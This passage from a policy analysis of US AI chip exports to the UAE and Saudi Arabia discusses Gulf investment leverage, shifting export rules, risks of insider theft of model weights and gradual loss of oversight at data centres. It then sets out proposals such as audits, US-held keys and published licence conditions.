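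American AI companies also depend on Gulf money, which Chavez warns could "invert leverage" by drawing them towards Emirati and Saudi priorities. A company might stay quiet about governance or human rights to keep its funding, and foreign capital could influence US export decisions. OpenAI's ties to Abu Dhabi have since grown through its agreements of November 2026, and it might ask BIS not to punish G42.

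MGX has invested in a Paris data centre built around the French AI company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing firm. Just Security interprets these investments as a sign that the Gulf states are interested in alternatives to both American and Chinese technology.

US policy has changed too often for US threats to be fully credible. In January 2025 the government issued a rule that would have capped the UAE's chip imports and placed controls on model weights. In May it announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it kept an older licence requirement for chips. In July 2026 it lifted that requirement for the companies that matter most. According to Just Security, this decision could be vulnerable under a new administration. The possibility of a reversal might make Abu Dhabi more careful, but it could also persuade Abu Dhabi to secure as much independent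 capacity as it can before that happens.

Supporters of the deals also dislike the uncertainty. At a Carnegie conference in May 2026, Mohammed Soliman criticised the lack of clarity in US export policy and warned that prolonged indecision could slow investment (Bhakta, 2026, *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race*). Georgia Adamson, by then at the Institute for Progress, said at the same event that the slow delivery of chips to G42 showed "a certain level of hesitancy" in Washington. That hesitancy gave US officials leverage, most of which they gave up with the July rule.

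A more basic weakness of threatening to end the relationship is that it deters only acts that someone would notice. Expelling Oracle would make the news within hours, but if an insider copied a weight file for an Emirati agency, Oracle might not find out for years, and the chips, guards and investments would stay in place. Even if OpenAI suspected the copying, it would have to decide whether to accuse a major partner on incomplete evidence.

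American control could also weaken gradually, without any order or theft. Chavez uses "drift" for a site that grows through small, apparently compliant additions until it is far larger than the one US officials reviewed. Staffing could drift too. For example, a G42 engineer might cover for an American administrator who goes on leave during a missile alert, and still have the password six months later. Lutnick's promise would still formally be met, and no single decision would have been big enough to trigger a response.

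### Proposals for stronger terms

Chavez proposes three layers of rules. An agreement between the governments would set limits, such as how large a site may grow before a new review. BIS's validated end user programme would supply standard audits, inspection rights and reports. Contracts like Microsoft's with G42 would turn these requirements into daily procedures, such as who may access what. The agreements would also have to define who has operational control and whose law applies, because Lutnick's statements and the launch announcement did not define either.

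The validated end-user programme is voluntary, and Chavez found no Gulf company that had joined it. He would simplify it and consider making it compulsory for very large sites and riskier partners. He also wants AI specialists at important US embassies, who could check compliance in person. Where local courts cannot support outside oversight, he recommends direct contractual control, monitoring while the systems run, and limited exposure to the most advanced models.

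These measures would make drift much easier to spot. They would help less against a secret copy unless inspectors checked storage systems and network records as well as chips. Chavez also insists that approvals must be fast, because Chinese companies will not wait for Washington. Fast approvals are hard to combine with careful inspection unless BIS gets many more technical staff, which he also recommends.

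In January 2026, two months after the department approved chips for G42 and Humain, Soliman argued that the department should publish the security requirements. BIS has already published conditions for exports to China, a more sensitive destination. According to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters of NVIDIA's H200 chips must list certain remote users, describe the buyer's physical security and have a third-party laboratory review each shipment. If the buyer rents out computing power, exporters must also verify that it will not pass on, without disclosure or permission, the weights of models trained on the chips. This condition doesn't address theft of an American company's model, but it shows that BIS can publish conditions on weights. Nobody outside the government and the companies knows whether the Gulf licences include any.

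Several other proposals would limit what a host government could gain from a takeover:

- Licences could require the secure enclaves and unannounced inspections that Patel and colleagues recommended, with the key server for any American model in the United States.
- Some commentators have suggested data embassies, Just Security reported in 2025. Bahrain already has a law that puts foreign customers' stored data under the law and courts of their home country, according to Al Tamimi's *Diplomatic Immunity for Data*.
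- Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control on models with specified technical features, so that every developer would know the threshold. If it covered transfers of weights within a country, the engineer's password in Abu Dhabi would be under control before any crisis began.

US-held keys are the most valuable of these measures for weight security because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to punish the UAE. Inspectors would still need to check that no Gulf partner had its own key.

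BIS could write any of these terms into Humain's next licence. Its best opportunity in the UAE is G42's renewal in April 2027, when it could make approval depend on outside audits and on keeping the keys for American models under American control. The eight US companies on the list have no renewal date, so BIS would have to change the regulation to bind them.
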